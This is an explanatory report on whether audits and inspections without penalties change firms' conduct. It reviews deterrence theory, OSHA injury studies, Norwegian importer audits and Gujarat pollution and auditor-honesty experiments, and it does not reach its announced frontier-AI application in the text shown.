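# Do audits and inspections change behaviour when no penalty follows? Evidence from regulation and its meaning for frontier AI

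## Why would an audit need a penalty behind it?

In an audit, someone outside the part of the firm under review, usually an independent third party, checks the firm against a stated standard. Audits are one form of monitoring, which also includes government inspections, laboratory tests and the reports that firms must file about themselves. Most regulated industries face some mixture of these. A paper mill, for instance, may hold a permit that limits the waste it can put into a river. The mill reports its own discharges, and an inspector occasionally visits to check. If the mill breaks its permit, the regulator may impose a sanction, or penalty, such as a fine, a closure order or the loss of a licence.

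Economists tend to study inspections and penalties together. *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy* (Cohen, 1998) covers inspections, sanctions, citizen lawsuits and informal public pressure under one heading. *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Shimshack, 2014) describes environmental laws without monitoring and enforcement as "largely nonbinding guidance". That is probably true when both are missing, but it leaves open how much inspections can do on their own.

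### From a check to changed conduct

Four things have to happen before a check changes what a firm does. Someone has to notice the violation (detection) and record that the firm does not meet a requirement (a finding). The finding then has to lead to a loss for the firm, or at least the threat of one (a consequence), and the firm has to change its conduct (a response). An audit supplies the detection and the finding, but the consequence has to come from a regulator, a court, a customer or someone else with power over the firm.

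In one Norwegian programme, audits and sanctions were separate steps. In 2007 the country's environmental agency began checking for hazardous substances among the 2,000 or so firms that imported goods such as toys and electronics from Asia. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes two kinds of audit. In an on-site audit, an official visited the firm and filled in a form about its products, its waste and its knowledge of the rules. In a self-audit, the firm filled in the same form and posted it back. The audit ended when an official read the form and recorded whether the firm was in violation. The agency then normally sent a warning letter with a deadline, and only firms that failed to respond adequately faced formal sanctions.

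On-site audits found at least one violation in 54 percent of firms, compared with 30 percent for self-audits. The agency assigned firms to the two kinds of audit at random, so both groups should have been about equally likely to have violations. Telle interprets the gap as evidence of evasive reporting, but allows that some firms may not have known the rules.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

The standard account of why penalties matter comes from two University of Chicago economists. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968/1974) assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more by breaking it than by using their time and resources in other ways. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1970/1974) applied the same reasoning to the agencies that enforce the law.

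For a regulated firm the model needs three quantities. Let *C* be the cost of complying, *F* the sanction in money, and *p* the probability that the regulator both detects a violation and punishes it. A firm that violates saves *C* for certain and loses *F* with probability *p*, so on average it comes out ahead by *C* − *pF*. It therefore complies when

*C* < *p* × *F*

The product on the right is the expected penalty. In Stigler's illustration, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction gives an expected penalty of $100. This is a first approximation because it treats the firm as indifferent to risk. *F* need not be a fine. Becker converted every kind of punishment into its monetary equivalent, so *F* can also be the monetary equivalent of a closure order or a lost licence.

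People get *p* wrong more often than any other quantity. Becker defined it as the share of all offences that end in conviction, which can be far below the share detected. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of research on crime, makes the related point that the certainty of punishment is the product of several conditional probabilities, one for each stage of the process. For a firm, these are the chance of an inspection, the chance that the inspector spots the violation, and the chance that the regulator then punishes it.

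An invented example shows why the last of these matters so much. Suppose compliance costs a firm $50,000 a year and the fine is $500,000.

| Case | Chance of inspection in a year | Chance the inspector spots the violation | Share of findings punished | *p* | Expected penalty | Does the firm comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | 80% | 2% | 0.4% | $2,000 | No |
| Inspections double | 50% | 80% | 2% | 0.8% | $4,000 | No |
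| Every firm inspected every year | 100% | 80% | 2% | 1.6% | $8,000 | No |
| Inspections as at the start, more findings punished | 25% | 80% | 60% | 12% | $60,000 | Yes |

Doubling the inspections raises the expected penalty from $2,000 to $4,000, and inspecting every firm every year raises it only to $8,000. With inspections at their starting level, complying becomes cheaper for the firm than violating once the regulator punishes more than half of its findings. A small increase in punishment wouldn't be enough, since going from 2 percent of findings to 4 percent would also raise the expected penalty only to $4,000. Because the factors multiply, the one closest to zero has the most room to raise the expected penalty. In this example, inspections can at most quadruple, while the share of findings punished could rise fiftyfold.

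An audit without a penalty can still work when compliance is cheap. If the repair cost $1,000 instead of $50,000, the firm would comply even in the first row. The problem arises when compliance is expensive, which is presumably also when outsiders most want to know whether the firm is complying.

The second row would look good in an annual report because it shows twice the inspections and, at first, twice the findings. Stigler criticised this kind of record. In fiscal 1966, the US Federal Trade Commission inspected 12,625 plants to police fur and textile labels and settled 213 cases, or one for every 59 plants. Stigler objected that such totals don't show whether the agency is doing too much or too little, and that they give it an incentive to pursue many easy cases instead of the violators who do the most damage.

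### Certainty and severity

Researchers call *p* the certainty of punishment and *F* its severity. In the simple formula, a 10 percent rise in either has the same effect. But Becker showed that certainty matters more than severity to offenders who like risk, and less to those who dislike it. Raising severity can also encourage worse offences. As Stigler pointed out, a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. There are also limits to fining very large firms.

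Most of the evidence favours certainty over severity as a deterrent. Tyler concludes in *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) that the perceived certainty of punishment is the most important factor in what people do. Nagin goes further and argues that the certainty of getting caught deters more than the severity of what follows.

That gives only limited support to audits without penalties. Audits catch people, but in Nagin's explanation getting caught is already a punishment, because an arrest can bring censure from friends and family and a loss of social and economic standing. These informal consequences may be far worse than the sentence. Nagin also describes a randomised trial of ways to make people pay court-ordered fines, in which the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. He takes it as a reminder that certainty deters only if it brings "a distasteful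 consequence". An audit finding that stays in a file has little in common with an arrest, though one that customers or investors read might come closer.

This evidence is about individuals, mostly people at risk of committing ordinary crimes. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2023) studied firms, using data on wastewater from US chemical plants. Where certainty and severity were both high, both reduced pollution, and certainty did more. Where both were low, raising either one was counterproductive. That second result is inconsistent with the simple formula, and it is a reason not to expect much from small increases in a weak threat.

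### What makes a threat credible

A penalty can deter in two ways. Specific deterrence is the change in the firm that the regulator inspected or punished. General deterrence is the change in other firms that see the punishment or anticipate their own. Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, warns that counting only the punished firm's response may seriously underestimate a fine's effect.

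In both cases the firm reacts to the penalty it expects, regardless of the penalty set in law. A sanction is credible if the firm believes it will follow a violation and cost more than complying. The regulator needs the legal power to impose such a sanction. In Stigler's table of maximum penalties, the heaviest public penalty for unfair methods of competition was an order to stop, which doesn't punish a firm for what it has already done. The regulator also needs enough staff, lawyers and money. Stigler noted that regulated businesses can lobby to keep an agency's budget small, and can burden the agency with costly work that forces it to drop other cases.

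The agency must also be willing to enforce the law, and for that it needs incentives as well as a mandate. Stigler called a mandate alone "an elegant admonition". Sometimes the public does not want the law enforced, and cutting the agency's budget is easier than repealing the law.

Firms cannot directly observe a regulator's willingness to penalise them, so they judge it from the regulator's record. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine increased compliance at US pulp and paper mills substantially more than an additional inspection did, and that non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. A regulator's reputation for penalising firms fades if it stops using its powers.

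The Norwegian programme came close to testing the table's second row. Before the audits began, the agency sent randomly selected importers a letter saying that it would audit more firms. Auditors later found violations in 41 percent of the firms that received the letter and 33 percent of those that did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Telle attributes the letter's lack of visible effect to the warnings. A firm that expects a second chance after detection has no reason to comply before it, and may even prefer to stay ignorant of the rules. This explanation fits the model well, but the experiment cannot prove it. Some firms may not have read or believed the letter, and a comparison of 327 audits could have missed a modest benefit.

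Other Norwegian enforcement data support this. Economists had puzzled over why firms seemed to obey environmental rules even though inspections were infrequent and fines rare. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, found that separating minor from serious violations mostly resolves the puzzle. Firms often committed minor violations, for which enforcement was lax, but committed fewer serious ones, which carried a credible threat of a penalty.

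### Why raw inspection data mislead

A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected firms is likely to make inspections look harmful, because regulators go where they expect trouble. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a programme in which the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, targeted sites with two to four times the average injury rate. Those sites would have more injuries than others even if every inspection did some good. The comparison can also make inspections look more effective than they are, because a site chosen after one unusually bad year will probably have a better year next, even without an inspection.

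A separate problem is that counts of violations rise when inspectors look harder. If the Norwegian agency had replaced all its postal forms with visits, its recorded violation rate might have gone from 30 percent to 54 percent without any firm changing its conduct. When firms report their own violations, a fall in the count can be just as misleading. Shimshack discusses a study of hazardous waste in which higher state environmental spending went with fewer serious violations but more record-keeping ones. Perhaps firms were handling waste better, or perhaps they had stopped reporting their lapses.

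Random assignment is the cleanest way to measure an audit's effect. The Norwegian agency grouped its importers by type, size and potential harm, put each group in random order, and audited from the top of the list until it had done enough audits. Any difference between audited and unaudited firms beyond chance is then an effect of the audit. But if audited firms talk to unaudited ones, the audits also influence the comparison group, and the estimate comes out too low.

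Such experiments are rare, so many researchers compare a plant's pollution with its inspections in an earlier period. Pollution this year cannot have caused an inspection last year, and the delay gives the plant time to react. In what Shimshack's review calls the seminal study of this kind, Wesley Magat and Kip Viscusi followed 77 US pulp and paper mills from 1982 to 1985 and found that discharges of oxygen-depleting waste fell by as much as 20 percent in the quarter after an inspection. The lag only partly solves the problem, because a chronically dirty plant was also dirty last year and may have been inspected for that reason. Better studies therefore also compare each plant with its own past.

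A third approach pairs inspected firms with similar ones that were not inspected. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* reviews a study by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, who matched 409 Californian firms that OSHA inspectors had picked at random with 409 others in the same industry and region. They matched firms because they did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn, so the department rated the causal evidence as moderate despite the random selection.

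### Teaching and shaming

The main rival explanation is that checks work by informing or embarrassing managers. The Norwegian data, which come from a regime that mostly sent warning letters, are consistent with this. Auditors found violations in 41 percent of firms that had not been audited in the previous year and 26 percent of firms that had. The improvement was larger after a visit than after a postal form.

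Telle argues that detection alone was "not sufficient" to produce such an improvement, and that a threat of sanctions was probably also needed. A firm with a warning on file does have more to fear from the next visit. But the experiment never varied the sanctions, so Telle's conclusion is an inference from the theory. Telle also describes an "education effect", in which an audit forces managers to learn the rules and so makes later compliance easier. Shimshack cites a survey of Danish livestock farmers in which those who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28 percent higher than the others, though conscientious farmers may be more likely both to learn the rules and to follow them.

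The formula can accommodate both mechanisms. Teaching lowers *C*, and shame adds to *F* without any help from the regulator, provided that someone whose opinion matters to the firm sees the finding. The formula does not account well for a manager who never made that calculation and fixes the problem because an inspector pointed it out. Alm and Shimshack, in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, conclude from pollution, safety and tax research that deterrence is important but cannot explain all of the recorded behaviour.

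An inspection that ends without a fine should improve conduct about as much as one that ends with a fine if inspectors mainly teach, but much less if firms are mainly weighing costs.

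## Do workplace safety inspections reduce injuries when no fine is imposed?

Researchers have compared inspections with and without penalties most directly in workplace safety. Several American studies found that injuries fell after inspections that led to a fine but not after those that didn't. This is not strong evidence that firms weigh costs, because US inspections that uncover a serious violation nearly always lead to a fine. Most of the inspections without fines had therefore found nothing serious, so the firm had less to fix.

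Most of this research concerns OSHA, which Congress established in 1970. There were good reasons to expect its inspections to have little effect. The agency carries out tens of thousands a year, but most workplaces rarely see an inspector, fines are low compared with the cost of fixing many hazards, and many injuries have nothing to do with OSHA's standards. Many early studies did find little effect. *Technical Notes for Research Synthesis*, from the US Department of Labor's research clearinghouse, CLEAR, describes one by Smith (1979), which compared firms inspected in March or April with those inspected in November or December. If inspections work quickly, the early group should have fewer injuries that year. It had 16 percent fewer in 1973, but in 1974 the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

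### Injuries after a fine

Gray and Scholz (1993), *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?*, found a much larger effect in 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. They looked at the yearly change in each plant's injuries, because OSHA sends inspectors to plants that already have many injuries. At plants that OSHA inspected and fined, injuries fell by 22 percent over the next few years. The working-paper version, *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, attributes the effect only to inspections with penalties. Since only a minority of plants received a fine, OSHA's enforcement as a whole reduced injuries in the sample by only about 2 percent.

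Later data showed a smaller effect. In *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, Gray and Mendeloff (2002) ran the same model on three periods, using plants in the 29 states where federal OSHA enforces the law. They counted injuries that caused days away from work or restricted the worker's duties. The published version, *The declining effects of OSHA inspections on manufacturing injuries, 1979-1998* (2005), gives somewhat higher figures for the first two periods, but both versions show the effect almost disappearing in the 1990s.

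| Period | Fall in injuries after an inspection with a penalty: working paper | Published version | Estimate that allows for how OSHA selects plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–85 | 15% | 19% | 22% |
| 1987–91 | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| 1992–98 | 1% | 1% | 7% |

The two versions' estimates probably differ because they count inspections differently. When the working paper treated any penalty within four years as a single event, its results nearly matched the published ones. The last column allows for the possibility that OSHA picks plants whose injuries are already getting worse. That column's 7 percent estimate for the 1990s is preliminary and comes from only 860 plants, nearly all with more than 250 employees.

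Gray and Mendeloff tried several explanations for the decline but could not fully account for it. More than a third of it arose because injuries that only restricted a worker's duties became a larger share of the total. Penalties never affected these injuries, which made up about half of the total by 1996. Employers were also paying more for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injured employees, so they may have had their own reasons to improve safety.

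In the 1990s, OSHA made fewer but longer inspections and put more emphasis on helping firms solve problems. If inspections reduce injuries mainly by teaching firms, each visit should have become more effective, but the measured effect fell, as did total penalties. This is at most weak evidence against the teaching explanation, because much else changed in those years.

The effect then reappeared in Pennsylvania. *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) covered single-site manufacturing firms there with more than ten employees from 1998 to 2005. Inspections with penalties reduced injuries by an average of 19 to 24 percent a year over the next two years. Haviland and colleagues found no such effect for inspections without penalties, or at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

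Measurement may explain part of the difference from the 1990s results. Haviland and colleagues used workers' compensation claims, while Gray and Mendeloff used a government survey that employers fill in. David Levine, one of the economists behind the California study of random inspections, warned Congress about relying on employers' own records. He noted that the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s. An inspection that makes a plant keep better records can therefore hide a real fall in injuries. Gray and Mendeloff doubted that better record-keeping mattered much, because it could not explain why the effect kept falling after 1991.

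### What the inspector found

These studies compare inspections that ended in a fine with inspections that didn't. Measuring what a fine adds would require comparing workplaces where inspectors found the same hazards but fined only some of the employers. Gray and Mendeloff report that in the early data, inspections that led to a fine and inspections that cited a serious violation overlapped by 95 to 99 percent, so inspections without a fine were almost always ones that cited no serious violation.

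Suppose inspectors visit 100 factories and find unguarded machines in 60 of them. OSHA fines only those 60, and they install guards. Their managers may have feared a second fine, or they may not have noticed the problem until an inspector pointed it out. Either way, injuries fall at the 60 fined factories and stay the same at the other 40, which had nothing to fix. A researcher would conclude that only inspections with penalties work, even if the fines had made no difference.

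CLEAR's reviewers assessed 27 studies of OSHA's activities and gave none the top rating for causal evidence. They rated five as moderate, and none of those five compared fined firms with unfined ones. The penalty studies by Gray, Scholz, Mendeloff and Haviland all received the lowest rating, because penalized firms probably have more hazards, or worse ones, than others.

Another problem with the 1979–85 data is that they include visits in which the inspector never examined the workplace. For most of that period, an inspector on a planned visit first checked the plant's injury records and left if its injury rate was below the manufacturing average. These visits never led to a penalty. About a third of plant-years with an inspection included a penalty in that period, compared with about two-thirds later. Gray and Scholz's finding that inspections without penalties had no effect was therefore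 based partly on visits in which the inspector only checked records.

Records checks can't be the whole explanation, since Gray and Mendeloff found no significant effect of inspections without penalties in any of their three periods. But their results for the 1990s are weak evidence on this point, because they could not detect an effect of inspections with penalties either. The most useful period is therefore 1987–91, although the model for those years includes inspections from up to three years earlier, when records checks were still common.

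A few other results come closer to showing what a finding can do without a fine:

- **Complaints from workers.** Inspections that followed a worker's complaint depended less on penalties for their effect than planned inspections did, according to earlier work by Scholz and Gray that Gray and Mendeloff cite. Workers who have complained once can see whether management fixed the problem, and they can complain again. That may do some of the work of a fine.
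- **Advice without enforcement.** Washington State offers employers safety consultations as well as inspecting them. CLEAR summarises two studies in which inspections there went with significantly fewer compensation claims. Consultations had no significant effect in one study and mixed results in the other. This counts against the idea that teaching is enough, though firms that ask for advice may differ from those that don't.
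- **Warning letters.** Manufacturers that received a letter about their increased chance of an inspection went on to have fewer injuries, in another study that CLEAR covers. The fall was larger if an inspection followed. CLEAR rated this evidence low as well. If the letters went to firms that had just had a bad year, some improvement was likely anyway.

In Washington, claims fell over ten years by about 25 percent at businesses with at least one citation and by 5 percent at businesses with no enforcement, according to *The evidence is in*. A citation, in OSHA's terms, is a formal finding of a violation. The comparison combines the effects of the visit, the finding and any fine, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

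### Why a small fine might work

Fines were low and inspections were rare, so the expected penalty was small and a 22 percent fall in injuries is surprising. Gray and Scholz concluded that their results fitted a "managerial attention" model better than a narrow deterrence model. Managers have many problems and deal with them as they come up. An inspection with a penalty makes safety a higher priority, and once managers are looking they may find cheap improvements they had missed.

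Mendeloff and Gray (2005) developed this idea further with a behavioural model in which a firm may not have been paying attention to safety. The standard model assumes that the firm has already chosen the best level of safety for itself. They found that injuries fell after inspections with penalties, including types of injury that OSHA's standards do not address. A firm that only wanted to avoid the next fine would have had little reason to prevent those injuries. CLEAR reports the same pattern in an earlier Pennsylvania study by Haviland's team.

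Scholz and Gray found in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* that the probability of a penalty and its size had unequal effects on accidents, another departure from the simple formula.

Under the attention model, audits without penalties might still change behaviour, because a serious finding could presumably get a manager's attention even without a fine. The data can't separate the effect of serious findings from that of fines, because the two nearly always occurred together.

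Recent work gives some support to larger fines. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) reports that enforcement was more effective with high penalties but not with low ones. It also reports that inspections were more effective when they produced an order to fix something. But inspectors issue orders where there is something to fix, so this comparison has the same weakness as the comparison of fines. In one American study in the review, lower death rates were associated with more inspections and consultations, but not with higher average penalties.

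### Larger workplaces

Haviland and colleagues found no effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees, and Mendeloff and Gray reported the same for 1992–98. The plants in Gray and Scholz's study were also large, but they did respond, so size alone cannot explain the lack of effect.

One possibility is that inspections lose their effect when they are repeated. Larger workplaces are inspected more often, and CLEAR describes two studies by Gray and Jones in which inspectors cited fewer hazards on each visit, with the biggest drop between the first and the second. Consistent with this, Gray and Mendeloff found that the effect of penalties declined first in the largest plants and later in the next largest. But OSHA had been inspecting for nearly a decade before their data began, so inspections at frequently inspected plants should already have lost most of the effect that repetition would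 remove.

Larger employers also tend to have safety specialists and company doctors, as Schubert and colleagues point out, so an inspector may have less to teach them. And a fine that worries the owner of a 50-person factory may matter little to a large corporation. But in one study that Schubert and colleagues review, repeat violations became less common after inspections at companies with 250 or more employees and more common at those with up to 20.

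Inspecting one site may not make a company's other sites safer. Schubert and colleagues describe an American study in which companies that had committed violations in one state later committed fewer there but more in other states. Another study found that an inspection at one site did not necessarily improve safety at the company's other sites. Haviland's Pennsylvania sample and the California study of random inspections included only single-site firms, so an improvement at the inspected site was an improvement for the whole firm, which would not be true of a large company with several sites.

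### Two reviews with different verdicts

Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) screened 11,947 records and kept 43 studies for their review, *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*. They found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and weaker evidence, moderate at best, that inspections without penalties have no effect.

Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) were more cautious in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, written for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of health research. They concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not in the short term, that the effect of fines is uncertain, and that the quality of the evidence is low to very low.

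The reviews disagree partly because they included different kinds of studies. Tompa and colleagues used peer-reviewed studies from January 1990 to June 2013, as Safety+Health's *Government inspections and fines lead to safer workplaces, researchers claim* reports. Mischke and colleagues searched further back and looked for unpublished work, but accepted only certain designs, such as randomised trials and studies that track the same firms over time. They included 23 studies, six of them about the opinions of workers or employers. Tompa and colleagues' 43 studies also covered topics such as awareness campaigns and smoke-free workplace laws, so the larger total doesn't mean their review had proportionately more evidence about fines.

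The bigger difference is in how the reviews grade evidence. Tompa and colleagues used a "best-evidence" approach, which gives a high grade when enough studies of reasonable quality agree. Cochrane's method gives non-randomised studies a low starting grade and lowers it further when results conflict. Cochrane's *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries* cites both reasons for rating the evidence poorly. Consistent but non-randomised studies can therefore count as strong evidence in one review and weak evidence in the other.

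Mischke and colleagues also divided the results by firm size and length of follow-up. In small firms, inspections with citations or more penalties could reduce injuries or improve compliance in the short term, but not in the medium term. Dividing the evidence this finely leaves few studies for each conclusion.

The Cochrane verdict on the effect of fines seems the better one. The agreement between the main studies is less reassuring because they share the same weakness, and Wayne Gray is an author of nearly all of them. Tompa and colleagues' category may also have been too broad to isolate fines. AWCBC, the association of Canadian workers' compensation boards, summarises the review as a finding about inspections that result in "citations or penalties", which groups recorded violations with fines. Mischke and colleagues found no usable studies of warnings, which would have been the closest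 thing to a recorded violation without a fine.

The newest review leaves unclear whether inspections reduce injuries when no fine is imposed. Schubert and colleagues pooled 12 studies and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25 percent lower risk of injury, with a margin of error from 3 to 43 percent. At least three of the studies looked only at inspections with penalties, so the average does not isolate the effect of an inspection alone. The results also varied greatly between studies. The two most recent studies, taken alone, gave a reduction of 11 percent.

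### Random inspections

The California study avoids the worst of these problems because it did not sort workplaces by what inspectors found. As Levine told Congress, the randomly inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the matched firms and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The improvement lasted at least five years. The study also found no sign that inspections harmed firms' sales, employment or survival. All the firms were in hazardous industries and had at least ten employees.

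This is good evidence that inspections reduce injuries, but the 9.4 percent is an average over all the random visits, whether or not they ended in a fine. Every visit may have reduced injuries by about 9 percent, or the visits that led to a penalty may have produced the whole reduction. In the second case, if half of the visits had led to a penalty, those visits would have had to reduce injuries by about 19 percent to produce the same average, which is the low end of what Haviland and colleagues found in Pennsylvania. If two-thirds had, the figure would be 14 percent. Levine lists three ways in which an inspection might improve compliance (the firm fixes a violation, the inspector provides information, or managers become more aware of safety) but does not say how much each contributed.

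A larger test comes from OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator. Its local offices often could not visit every workplace on their target lists, so software chose at random which ones to inspect. Arnold Ventures reports results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen reduced injuries that caused days away from work by 3 percent over the year of the inspection and the next three years. For the roughly 80 percent of chosen workplaces that inspectors visited, the reduction was 4 percent. Neither result met the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

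*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a higher estimate for the same programme, at 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer per inspection. The lower estimate is conservative because OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the comparison group within three years, which makes the two groups more alike. The longer period probably explains some of the difference too.

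The lottery could not separate the effect of the visit from that of the fine either, because it assigned the advice, the finding and the threat of a fine together. According to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues, inspectors arrived unannounced, walked through the site and then discussed any violations with managers, as well as the strengths and weaknesses of their safety programme. If there were violations, OSHA issued a citation a few weeks later and typically a fine, which it often reduced if the employer had fixed the problem immediately. This reduction gave managers a financial reason to act quickly, even when they ended up paying little.

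To isolate the effect of the fine, a regulator would have to find similar violations at many firms and decide by lottery which firms to fine and which only to warn. None of these studies used such a lottery. Even with one, the firms that were only warned would know that OSHA could fine them next time. Every inspection in this literature carried that threat, including those that ended without a penalty. So even if inspections without fines reduce injuries, inspections by someone with no power to fine might not.

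Johnson and colleagues also used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. Both estimates assume the same number of inspections and no change in fines.

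## How should penalties be aimed if inspections are to cut pollution?

Workplaces that OSHA picked by lottery faced an inspection, its findings and the threat of a fine all at once. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer to separating the effects of these. The state's pollution regulator more than doubled its inspections at several hundred factories and issued more than twice as many citations, but it imposed few if any extra penalties that cost the factories money, and pollution hardly changed.

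### Twice the inspections in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board and report on it in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). It covered 960 small and medium-sized plants that the board considered potentially heavy polluters, nearly half of them in textiles. The board's rules required it to inspect medium-sized plants every 90 days and small ones once a year, but it was short of staff and made about half the required visits.

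The board can impose much harsher penalties than OSHA's typical fine. Its inspectors write a report on each visit, often with air and water samples, and other officials decide how to respond. They can send a letter, issue a citation, threaten to close the plant in 15 days, or close it, sometimes by having the utility cut off its water or electricity. The median closure lasted 24 days.

The extra inspections ran for two years from mid-2009 at a randomly chosen half of the plants. According to the working paper *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014), each new team paired a retired scientist the board had rehired with a serving engineer. Every morning the team received a random list of plants to visit. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were getting extra visits.

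Those plants received 3.24 inspections a year, compared with 1.40 for the rest. Inspectors found roughly twice as many plants over the legal limit, and citations more than doubled. The board also threatened closure more often. But closures, utility cut-offs and orders to install equipment increased only by amounts that could easily be due to chance.

Near the end, independent teams, mostly from university engineering departments, measured the plants' pollution. The board promised not to use the results for enforcement. In the comparison group, 61 percent of readings were within the limit. The extra inspections raised that share by 3.6 percentage points, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.087). Average pollution fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could not be distinguished from no change. The extra inspections had no detectable effect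 on how much plants spent on pollution equipment.

Managers may have missed much of the increase in inspections. Nobody told them about it, and when interviewers asked how often inspectors had come, their answers reflected less than half of the actual increase.

The board also sent a random selection of plants a letter reminding them of their pollution limits. The letter had no significant effect on pollution or compliance, according to the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). Norwegian importers had responded just as little to a letter about coming audits. The plants in Gujarat already knew their limits, at least in principle, so the letter's lack of effect there is only weak evidence that teaching firms the rules doesn't change their conduct.

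### Which violations led to a penalty

The board largely reserved its costly penalties for plants that exceeded the limit at least five times over. In the first year, inspectors found about as many of these plants in the group given extra, random inspections (35) as in the comparison group (33). They recorded readings above ten times the limit at 10 and 12 plants, respectively. The extra inspections mostly uncovered moderate violations, for which a plant could expect little more than a citation.

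Duflo and colleagues organized the board's correspondence with the plants into 7,423 sequences of events, each beginning with an inspection. The board took no further action after 87 percent of these inspections. It first responded with a warning in 9.5 percent of cases and a penalty in 2.2 percent. A plant that had already received a warning was much less likely to get another warning or a penalty when the board next decided what to do. When the board did persist, penalties and repairs both became more common with each exchange.

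One plant's file shows how long this could take. Inspectors visited in September 2008, and the plant did nothing. In January the board ordered it to close, and 16 days later the plant documented new pollution equipment. Inspectors came back twice and again got no response. In May the board ordered a second closure, and eight days later the plant reported a change to its production process. The board let it reopen in June after another inspection and another change. This is only one case, but both times the plant ignored the inspectors until the board ordered it to close.

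Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra inspections had little effect because they were badly targeted. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. To estimate how much targeting mattered, they built a model in which the regulator has a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. In their simulations, inspections targeted by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

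The experiment therefore only partly supports the view that inspections without penalties achieve nothing. As that view predicts, findings doubled, costly penalties did not noticeably increase, and conduct hardly changed. But the researchers never varied the penalties. Their hypothesis is that the result was weak because of where the inspectors went, and they also conclude that the board had poor information about which plants were polluting. The plants also still faced the threat of punishment, since the board closed 3 percent of them more than once during the experiment, including one plant five times.

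There was also some improvement, which came from plants that had been slightly over the limit. They presumably had the least to fix, so even a small threat may have been enough.

Besides better targeting, another possible remedy was to penalise more of the many plants that the random visits found at one to five times the limit. But the board had few suitable penalties. Shutting a factory for three weeks for being 20 percent over the limit would be hard to defend, and a letter costs the factory nothing. A modest fine might have suited these cases, but nobody tested one.

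### Honest audits and the threat behind them

The same economists ran another experiment in Gujarat in the same years, on private auditors. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a client. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that would typically have cost about $800 to do properly, so presumably some auditors never took the measurements.

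*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' readings with those of engineers who measured the same pollutants at the same plants soon afterwards. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously low.

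The researchers changed the rules for about half of the 473 plants in the study. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned more than inaccurate ones. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

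Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Honest audits still seem to have cut pollution, unlike extra inspections, and to have done so at different plants.

| | Extra random inspections | More honest audits |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator received | More than twice as many inspection reports | Far fewer false reports of compliance |
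| Average pollution | Down 0.105 standard deviations; could be chance | Down 0.21 standard deviations |
| Share of readings within the limit | Up 3.6 percentage points; borderline | Up 2.7 percentage points; could be chance |
| Where the improvement was | Plants slightly over the limit | The dirtiest plants |

The auditors could not punish plants, but their reports went to a board that could. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or power at about a tenth of the plants that filed audits. When its own inspectors found a reading below 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10 percent of cases. For readings above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent of cases. An honest audit report was therefore much more likely to lead to punishment for a very dirty plant than for a slightly dirty one, and the very dirty plants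 were the ones that cut their pollution.

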